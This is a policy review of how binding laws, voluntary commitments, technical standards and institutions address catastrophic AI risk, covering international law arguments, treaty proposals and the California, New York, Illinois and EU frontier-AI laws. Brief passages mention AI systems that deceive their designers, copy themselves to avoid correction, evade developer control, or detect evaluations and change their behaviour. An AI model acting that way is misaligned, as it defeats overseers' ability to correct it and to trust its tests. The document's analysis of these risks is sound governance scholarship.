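# Legal obligations compared with voluntary commitments, technical standards and institutions for reducing catastrophic risk from AI

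## What is being compared, and by what tests

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms human well-being across the world, up to and including human extinction. Nuclear war and biological weapons are familiar sources of such risk, and many researchers now count artificial intelligence (AI) among them. Governments and AI companies try to reduce the risk from AI mainly through binding legal duties, voluntary commitments, technical standards, and institutions that test, inspect and coordinate. Most of these measures concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

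A government can combine the four approaches, for instance by passing a law that makes a standard compulsory and creating an agency to check compliance. The disagreement is over which to rely on most. The answer depends on whether legal force changes behaviour, whether rules can cover hazards nobody foresaw, and whether legislatures and treaty negotiators can adopt binding rules in time.

### What counts as catastrophic

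Scholars disagree on how much harm makes a catastrophe global. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *Global catastrophic risks*, require only the potential to do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Baum (2009), in a review of their book, reports their rough threshold as 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, set a far higher threshold. As quoted by the news site ScienceAlert, they define a global catastrophe as one that kills about a tenth of the world's population or has a comparable impact. A tenth of today's population is roughly 800 million people.

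Statutes can use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. SB 53, a law on frontier developers that California enacted in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (archive copy in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

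Bostrom and Ćirković's figure of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times the statutory threshold. That threshold is a legislative choice, and an earlier draft of the bill set it at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A low threshold makes sense in a statute because a regulator wants to hear about a failure that kills 60 people before the same failure kills millions. Still, a law can address "catastrophic risk" as it defines the term and do little about the risk of a global catastrophe. The definition also leaves out harm that builds up over many incidents, none of which passes the threshold alone.

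### Routes to catastrophe, and one estimate

The most familiar route to catastrophe is misuse, in which a person or state uses an AI system to develop a weapon or attack computer networks. In a loss of control, the system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, and may deceive them or copy itself to avoid correction. A third route is theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, which gives the thief the model's capabilities without the developer's safeguards. Races between companies or states make all three more likely because they leave less time to find faults before release.

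Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give numerical estimates for several of these routes. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new AI-specific precautions and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

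Without new precautions, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (which covers misuse, loss of control and accidents), 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. With pragmatic efforts, these figures fell to about 12%, 12% and 7%. Model theft was not a separate category.

These probabilities include outcomes too small to count as a global catastrophe in the scholarly sense. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on a civilisational scale, and $100 billion is a hundredth of the $10 trillion threshold. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The difference in definition explains part of that gap, and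 who was asked may explain another part. Specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They acknowledge that the estimates behind this argument summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The drop between the two scenarios shows that the panel thought moderate effort would remove a good part of the risk and leave a good part in place. It does not show which kind of effort to choose, because each expert imagined a different package of measures and the study did not ask which measures work.

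### Why a developer's own incentives fall short

A developer has reasons to be careful, because an accident can bring lawsuits, regulation and a ruined reputation. Economists would still expect it to take too little care, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. They call such harm an externality.

Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a disaster by p, and the disaster would do harm H. Society gains from the precaution whenever p × H is greater than c. The developer bears only a share s of the harm, and it also loses d in profit to faster rivals if the precaution delays a release. It gains only if p × s × H is greater than c + d. For example, take a disaster that would cost $1 trillion and a $50 million precaution that makes it less likely by one in ten thousand. The expected saving is $100 million, so society gains. But a company with $100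 billion to lose can bear at most a tenth of the harm, so its own expected saving is at most $10 million. Because this is less than the $50 million cost, the company declines the precaution even before counting the profit lost to delay.

The delay also makes this a problem between companies. Each developer might accept a slower pace if all the others did, but the first to slow down would alone be at a disadvantage. The Delphi panel's ratings are consistent with this. Experts rated users and the wider public as highly to extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and they placed the main responsibility on general-purpose developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, concludes that voluntary action by developers is insufficient and that AI needs rules with enforcement. The survey did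 not test that conclusion, which rests on the economic argument. That argument is strong, but it establishes only that some outside pressure is necessary. Regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency rules could each provide it.

Governments also compete with one another, and developers under competitive pressure have a motive to lobby for weaker rules. Saeri and colleagues warn that governments and developers, the two groups with the most responsibility, could therefore weaken together, when the hope was that each would make up for the other's failures.

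### Four approaches on one range

A legal obligation is a duty on a state or company whose breach has legal consequences. It may be an ex ante duty, which requires precautions before any harm occurs, or a liability, which requires payment afterwards. For example, SB 53 imposes an ex ante duty on large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.

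A voluntary commitment is a public promise that its maker did not have to give and can usually withdraw, such as the promises on AI risk that leading companies made to the White House in July 2023. A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to do, measure or document something, and it is optional unless a law or contract requires it. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is a standard in a broad sense, and describes how an organisation can identify and rank the risks of its AI systems. Institution-building means creating bodies with the staff, expertise, access or authority to test, inspect, advise or coordinate. One such body is the UK's AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) classes the institute's work as evaluation before deployment.

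The approaches are less separate than these definitions suggest. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a better way to relate them, by dividing the legal character of international agreements into three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the actors it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each dimension can vary independently of the others. "Soft law", which usually means norms that state expectations without binding anyone, is low on obligation but may be as precise as any treaty.

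The first five rows of the table use examples and ratings from Abbott and colleagues. The last two apply their scale to a company's safety framework.

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
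| Technical standards | Low | High | Low |
| World Bank, UN specialised agencies | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Safety framework, no law requiring it | Low | As the company chooses | Low |
| The same framework under SB 53 | High | Largely as the company chooses | Moderate |

A framework that no law requires is a promise that the company writes, interprets and may rewrite, and the company itself decides whether it has kept it. SB 53 changes obligation most, because a large developer that breaks its own framework now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Delegation also rises, because the state's Attorney General can sue and a court then decides. Precision hardly changes. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer sets those thresholds and may change them if it publishes the change and a justification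 within 30 days. The developer therefore has a firm duty to obey a text it writes itself, which is stronger than a promise but much weaker than a rule against releasing a dangerous model.

A high score on all three dimensions is not always an advantage. Abbott and colleagues define legalization by a rule's form and deliberately leave out how strict it is and whether anyone obeys it, so a non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty. They also point out that precision can weaken a rule. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly" but not for a limit of 55. Vague wording causes problems mainly where no court or agency exists to interpret it, because those the rule governs then interpret it for themselves. Where such a body exists, lawmakers often choose a broad rule on purpose and let the courts fill it in as cases arise, as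 the US Congress did with the Sherman Antitrust Act. Abbott and Snidal (2000) add in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states and firms often prefer the softer forms, even though hard law has advantages too.

### The seven tests

Obligation, precision and delegation do not cover everything that matters for a technology that changes within months and crosses borders at once. They leave out, for example, how quickly an arrangement can be revised and where it applies. A fair comparison therefore needs to ask the same questions about every arrangement. Rost similarly applied six questions from political theory to the EU's AI Act, the UK institute, the voluntary commitments of AI companies and three other arrangements. He presents his ratings as one analyst's judgements and his patterns as hypotheses. The seven tests here are more practical.

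1. Whom does it bind? A treaty binds states, and it usually reaches a company only when a state acts on it. A statute with a size threshold leaves smaller developers free, whatever their models can do.

2. What does it require? It may demand a result (do not release a model with a given capability), a procedure (test for that capability first) or disclosure (publish what the tests found). A company can satisfy a disclosure duty in full and still release the model.

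3. Who checks? Verification is checking, by someone other than the bound party, that the party has kept a duty or promise. It takes access and skill, and with AI even those may not be enough: Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour.

4. What follows a breach? The answer may be a fine, a court order, damages, a lost contract or only embarrassment. For the largest catastrophes a penalty after the event comes too late, so what counts is whether a breach has consequences before any harm occurs.

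5. How fast can its makers change it? A company can revise a policy in a week. A legislature may need years, unless it has delegated the details to an agency.

6. How easily can a party abandon it? Speed has a price here, since a policy that a company can strengthen in a week it can also weaken in a week. Binding law is not proof against exit either. Most arms control treaties allow a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", and the state itself is the judge of that.

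7. How far does it reach across borders? If one country restricts AI with dangerous capabilities and others do not, as MIT's summary observes, the whole world may remain at risk, including the country that acted.

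## Legal duties of states

States are bound by treaties and by customary rules, which are general practices that they accept as law. They have not yet concluded a treaty on the risk that AI might cause human extinction, and lawyers disagree about what duties they have without one. Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, found that technologies such as AI and bioengineering did not fit neatly into any existing international regime, which left each country more or less free to develop them without safeguards. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to act, under law that they accepted for other purposes. If they are right, a government that ignores the risk is already breaching international law, even without a treaty on AI.

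### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues begin their argument with a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language-processing AI. More than a third of respondents thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Other researchers see no such threat, and Druzin and colleagues accept that science has not settled the matter. They claim only that the probability is above zero and that the harm would be irreversible.

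The precautionary principle in international law holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, concerns environmental damage and covers only "cost-effective measures". Druzin and colleagues argue that it has since become a general principle of international law. It appears in treaties on the ozone layer, the climate, the seas, biodiversity, chemicals and biotechnology. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement lets governments adopt provisional health measures when the evidence of danger is incomplete, and an EU court has extended the principle to public health and consumer safety. Druzin and colleagues add that environmental law began partly as a way to protect human life, so its principles also suit a life-threatening technology such as AI.

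This argument works only if the precautionary principle requires states to act, rather than merely permitting them to. The best support for such a requirement is a 2011 opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Chamber linked precaution to due diligence, the standard of effort international law expects from a state with a duty to prevent harm. A state fails to meet this standard if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the scientific evidence is insufficient. Some lawyers would go further and reverse the burden of proof, keeping a product off the market until its maker shows that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues concede that this version lacks sufficient international support, but they think it is logical for AI because developers are best placed to understand the dangers of their own products.

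Precaution is hard to enforce because few international courts could hear a complaint that a state had ignored it. The right to life helps because human rights treaties have their own courts and committees. Both the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) of 1966 and customary law protect this right. Its negative form forbids state agents to kill arbitrarily, which does not apply to a private AI company. But the right also imposes positive duties, under which a state must protect people from threats it did not create. The European Court of Human Rights has applied such a duty to a natural disaster. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the ICCPR, includes disease and environmental degradation among the relevant threats.

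The hardest step is proving the risk. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of particular people. The risk of extinction from AI would probably fail that test. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on General Comment No. 36, the UN Human Rights Committee's guidance on the right to life, which requires due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable" threats. Under this guidance, a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. They also cite European cases about dangerous activities, such as a waste site or a reservoir near homes, in which the state had a duty to take precautions before any accident.

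The article concludes that states must keep assessing the risk from AI and must create a legal framework that deters threats to life. The European cases suggest that this framework should regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the dangerous activity, and should require everyone who carries it out to take precautions. The article deliberately leaves open what form AI regulation should take, so a government that accepted all its premises would still have to decide whether to license large training runs, inspect them or prohibit some.

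### The case against the United States

A narrower version of the argument is that the United States has breached Article 6(1) of the ICCPR, which protects the right to life, by leaving the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) largely unregulated. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most intellectual tasks. The US ratified the covenant in 1992 and is home to most of the leading AI developers. The Committee reads Article 6(1) as requiring adequate measures against reasonably foreseeable threats.

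The threat must first be foreseeable. The Committee has not defined "foreseeable", but the 2023 update of the US government's National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan lists "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among long-term risks. The government also knows that companies such as OpenAI openly pursue AGI. The threat comes from private companies, and the Committee holds that a state must protect people from companies based on its territory. The Committee also extends this duty to people abroad when activities on the state's territory have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on their lives. Finally, adequate measures must exist, and the US could adopt licensing and supervision for AI as it has for other dangerous activities.

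A critic must now show that US measures are inadequate, which is harder than showing that none exist. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California has since enacted SB 53. That statute counts towards American compliance because the covenant applies to every part of a federal state. The Committee has not said in detail what adequate measures are, and the European Court lets states choose among reasonable means.

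The evidence on foreseeability is also weaker than it seems, because it relies heavily on one sentence in a planning document from an earlier administration. A change of president does not change what the state knew, but a later government could reply that it has reassessed the evidence and disagrees with the earlier view.

### The 2025 climate opinion

States also have a customary duty to prevent serious harm beyond their borders. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, explained this duty in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight as statements of the law. This one was unanimous, one of only five in the Court's history of almost 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law.

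The International Court of Justice applied the duty to the global climate, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct damage by one state to another, such as a factory polluting a shared river. The court also explained that this is a duty of conduct, which means a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm but need not succeed. That includes assessing risks, following the science, adopting and enforcing suitable rules, taking precautionary measures where necessary, and notifying and consulting other states.

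Jutta Brunnée, an international lawyer, explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that the Court judges a risk by both its probability and its severity, and expects more effort as either rises. The Court also adopted the Seabed Chamber's view that a state may not disregard plausible indications of serious risk. A state can breach the duty before any harm occurs. Because a state owes this duty to all others, any of them may invoke it, even one that has suffered no injury.

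Judging AI risk this way would make even low estimates matter. The lowest tournament forecast from the previous section, a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths, amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. The Court did not endorse multiplying probability by harm, and a judge might give little weight to the forecasts. But a government could not dismiss the risk merely because it is improbable.

Parts of the reasoning clearly apply outside environmental law. The duty grew out of *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about naval mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. The Court took its account of due diligence partly from a 2007 judgment on the duty to prevent genocide. If a government knew that a company on its territory was about to release an AI system that would disable hospitals abroad, it would struggle to argue that international law required nothing of it merely because the harm was not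 environmental.

The climate opinion's due diligence standard transfers less easily to AI, because due diligence measures whether a state has fulfilled an obligation and does not create one. Christina Voigt, who represented a conservation body in the proceedings, stresses this point in Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025). A lawyer who wants to apply due diligence to AI must first find an obligation, such as the right to life or the general rule in *Corfu Channel*, which concerned a danger the state knew about.

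The climate standard is strict partly because the evidence is strong. The International Court of Justice called the standard "stringent" after finding that the character of the climate risk was "indisputably established". It relied on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it treats as the best available science. AI has the *International AI Safety Report*, with contributors from 33 countries, but experts still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

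Climate law also has a shared target, the Paris Agreement's limit of 1.5°C of warming, against which a court can judge a state's effort. AI has no such target. Voigt notes that non-binding standards can help define due diligence, so technical standards and voluntary commitments might in time show what a careful state does about AI. For now, the opinion gives much stronger support to a duty to investigate the cross-border dangers of AI than to a duty to license or stop a particular model.

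### Objections and replies

The legal status of the precautionary principle is in dispute. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body said that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel found no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised it as general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist on the principle, has argued that in general international law it covers only the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite all three in their notes, but their main text presents the principle as widely accepted. The 2025 climate opinion strengthens the principle by making it part of due diligence, but only within the duty to prevent environmental harm. The better reply to these doubts is that the right-to-life argument does not need a general principle of precaution, because General Comment No. 36 already requires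 due diligence if an AI catastrophe is reasonably foreseeable.

That reply relies more on foreseeability, for which the Committee's own decisions offer limited support. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained that rising seas would make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that a threat need not be imminent. The Committee considered the future threat and found breaches of other rights, but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A complaint about AI would rest on much less certain evidence than measurements of sea-level rise.

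The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that governments should wait to regulate AI until they know more, because he considers its benefits certain and its existential risk speculative. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects more broadly that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. This objection has some force for AI, since delaying useful medical systems could also lead to deaths. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself accepts precaution against potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, and that waiting is dangerous when there may be no chance to correct a mistake. Their reply is a good argument against doing nothing, but it gives less help in choosing between an inexpensive reporting rule and an expensive halt to development, because precaution requires only cost-effective measures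 and nobody knows how much risk each would remove.

The US rejects several of the premises about the ICCPR. It disputes the Committee's view that the covenant protects people abroad, and it has objected to the Committee's account of duties concerning private companies. The Committee monitors the treaty, but its interpretations do not bind states as a court judgment would. The dispute over people abroad matters less for an extinction risk than for disasters that strike mainly in other countries, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill everyone in the United States, where the US accepts that the covenant applies. The objection about private companies is more serious, because companies build the models.

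Critics also object that the duty would be impossibly broad. They ask whether, if a state must prevent every foreseeable threat to life from activities on its territory, the US must prevent every death in the world that it could. Due diligence avoids this result by requiring only reasonable measures, but that flexibility also weakens the duty. A government that commissions annual risk assessments and funds a testing institute could plausibly claim to have met that standard, even if its scientists want far more. The duty is therefore more useful against a state that does nothing than against one that acts but does too little.

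Enforcement is also weak. The US has not accepted the procedure under which individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee. It has accepted complaints from other states, but governments have almost never brought these under the covenant, and the Committee could only recommend a remedy. Druzin and colleagues hope that litigants will copy climate campaigners, who have taken governments to human rights courts. In 2024 an association of older women won a case against Switzerland over its climate policy at the European Court of Human Rights. A similar case about AI could make a European government assess the risk or regulate the models that companies sell in its country. But most of the leading developers are based in the US and China, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

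The argument may have more effect in diplomacy. Other governments could cite the duty when they ask the US or China for information about dangerous systems, and a state that refused might damage its reputation. The argument could also cause a backlash, since American politicians could present AI regulation as a foreign demand. Precaution can also help a state that wants to act alone. WTO rulings allow a government to base a health measure on a respected minority opinion among scientists. A country that restricted imports of a dangerous AI system could use those rulings to defend itself against a trade complaint. It would need to establish only that precaution permits action, which is much easier than establishing a duty to regulate.

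### Duties that states accept expressly

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Its parties must manage the risks that AI systems pose to all three. They must also assess whether to ban or temporarily halt any uses that are incompatible with those values, but each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible.

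The convention does little about the risk of a global catastrophe. As Druzin and colleagues point out, it does not specifically address existential risk, and its drafters deliberately kept its principles general. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use, which could include a model that escapes control during training. Parties may apply the convention's duties to private companies or deal with companies through other suitable measures. They report their actions to a conference of the parties, and no court can penalise a breach. On the scale from the previous section, the convention is high on obligation and low on precision and delegation, much like the first ozone treaty.

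National law can also impose duties on a government. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, requires the Department of Homeland Security to work with other agencies to assess global catastrophic and existential risks, including those from pandemics, nuclear war and emerging technologies. The department must repeat the assessment every ten years, which is far too long an interval for AI. The act also calls for a strategy to meet the population's basic needs if a catastrophe occurs. It does not require any agency to make a catastrophe less likely, and it places no duty on AI developers. But a government that publishes such an assessment will find it harder to claim later that a threat was unforeseeable.

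Some researchers want a broader treaty that states can add to over time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the main proposals. AI governance researchers José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour a framework convention, in which states would first agree on general duties and institutions and then negotiate protocols with precise rules, as they did for the ozone layer. This lets states begin before they agree on the details, but they might stop after the general part. To reduce that risk, Villalobos and Maas would list the planned protocols and deadlines in the convention itself, set out from the start how an international body will check compliance, and offer members benefits such as access to markets.

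Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a similar plan, with limits based on risk and nine possible protocols. Above a "tolerable" level of risk, only a joint international laboratory could develop a model. Above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could develop one until adequate safeguards existed.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a more definite trigger, the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. More computation tends to produce more capable models, and it requires many specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. By common estimates, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the lowest threshold would cover models that are now far behind the most advanced ones. Scholefield and colleagues would let national AI safety institutes, such as the UK's, set the threshold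 and revise it as training becomes more efficient.

Their treaty is conditional because it would allow development above the threshold only while the risks remained acceptable. Safety institutes or other public bodies would test a model periodically during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and safety management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian systems.

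To detect secret projects, states would track sales of AI chips and require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power they use. States could also look for data centres with satellite images and energy-use data. Inspectors, perhaps from an international body, could visit suspicious sites. Chips that report their own location or use would help, but they need more research. Scholefield and colleagues consider US and Chinese membership essential.

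The plan's weakest point is the decision to pause. Under the treaty, institutes would need to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but testers cannot yet certify that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the UK institute has said this about its own tests. A model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, while one that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. The institutes might therefore stop nearly every advanced model or none, depending on how strong a proof of safety they demanded.

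Nuclear regulators can use numerical goals, such as the US goal of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, because they have decades of experience with reactors. AI regulators have no comparable experience. States would also enforce each pause themselves, and a government might protect a favored domestic company. An international inspectorate could expose that choice but not reverse it.

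Many experts doubt that governments will agree to any such treaty soon and would rather strengthen soft law. But unlike the existing-duty argument, the conditional treaty would set out what a state must do, and when, before a catastrophe occurs.

### State duties and company promises

A state's legal duty can cover developers that have made no commitments, including future companies and the state's own military laboratories. It also remains in force when a company changes its management or strategy. A government can fulfil this duty by ordering a company to stop, demanding its records or entering its premises. Governments can also arrange a joint slowdown, whereas rival companies that agreed to slow down might break competition law. Two governments can each agree to restrain their companies if the other does the same, and can let inspectors check compliance.

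A company promise has other strengths. A developer can make one soon after discovering a new capability, without waiting for a vote or a ratification. The promise can set an exact limit, such as no release if a model passes a particular test, whereas international law requires only reasonable measures. It can cover the company's offices in every country, whichever treaties those countries have signed. A developer can also act on a suspicion too weak to persuade a court that a threat was foreseeable. By contrast, a state's duty to prevent a catastrophe has little effect on developers until a legislature turns it into rules they must follow.

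## Binding duties on AI developers through statutes and liability

The European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws that directly bind frontier developers. These laws mainly impose duties to test, document and report before harm occurs. Liability also applies, and it needs no special statute because courts already order companies to pay for harm they wrongfully cause. It lets developers choose their own precautions but makes them pay if those choices lead to harm.

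### The case for legal force

A law binds companies that would not volunteer. In passing SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all developers reported consistently and fully enough to protect the public, according to the text in AGORA. Voluntary schemes have a selection problem because the least careful developer has the most to lose by joining.

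A law also protects careful companies from rivals that cut corners. If a developer would lose $200 million in business by running a safety test that its competitors skip, requiring every competitor to run the test would prevent most of that loss. A company that wants to be careful may welcome regulation for this reason. However, rivals that the law does not cover, such as those abroad or below a size threshold, can still gain business by skipping the test.

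Only a law can compel a company to disclose information it would rather keep private. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months, which gives the state some information about systems the public may never see. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

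Employees often know about a danger before any official does. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what the company has done.

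This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but an engineer outside the safety team may have less protection when reporting a danger that involves no legal violation. The act also does not include journalists among the permitted recipients of reports.

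Finally, a company can rewrite its own framework but cannot repeal a law that binds it. However, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A developer that dislikes the act can lobby Congress to preempt it, but that is slower and more public than changing a company policy.

### The four laws compared

The American laws share a template, but the EU's law gives its regulator considerably more power. The EU column covers only the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm in the EU.

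| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Enacted in 2026, audits from January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Providers of models above 10²⁵ training operations, and of others that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Much as in California | Much as in California |
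| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Publish and obey a framework, report on new models, report incidents | As in California, plus registration | As in California, plus registration and an annual independent audit |
| Whistleblowers | Protection under a general EU directive | Protection in the act | No protection in the act | Protection in the act |
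| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the EU law gives a regulator an express power to stop a release. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. But a developer does not need the Commission's permission before it releases a model, so the Commission has to learn of a danger and act on it in time.

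The three American laws contain no such power. A developer in California can report a serious risk and release the model the same day if its own framework allows the release. If the developer releases the model in violation of its framework, the act's only remedy is a civil penalty.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. The act lacks California's whistleblower protections, which Illinois adopted, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

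The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so its law covers more models, including some that are no longer among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, as Third Way explains in *What Are Frontier AI Models*. California has no equivalent power. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. Until it does, a developer that builds a dangerous model with less computation than the threshold stays outside the act.

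SB 53 also treats the developers it covers unequally. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. But the act's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties faces no penalty under it.

Illinois's AI safety law is the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must examine the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act, as Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to state officials, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency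 and audit requirements*.

Such an audit can show that a developer followed its framework, but a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. Officials also may not see the most important findings because of the redactions, which may cover trade secrets and security.

Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that skipping the audit violates the Illinois law and that a developer faces up to $3 million for each repeat violation, the same penalty structure as New York's. Other states require less. Connecticut's law covers only internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

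### The first year's record

Little public information exists about SB 53's first year, partly because the act exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish anonymised summaries, but only from January 2027. Through 2026, therefore, outsiders could not count the incidents that developers had reported or learn how officials responded.

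*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the basic approach of California's SB 53. Early rules for a fast-moving technology may entrench bad policy, but late ones may leave people exposed. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own precautions while requiring them to disclose evidence, which officials can use to check the companies' claims and write better rules later. Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

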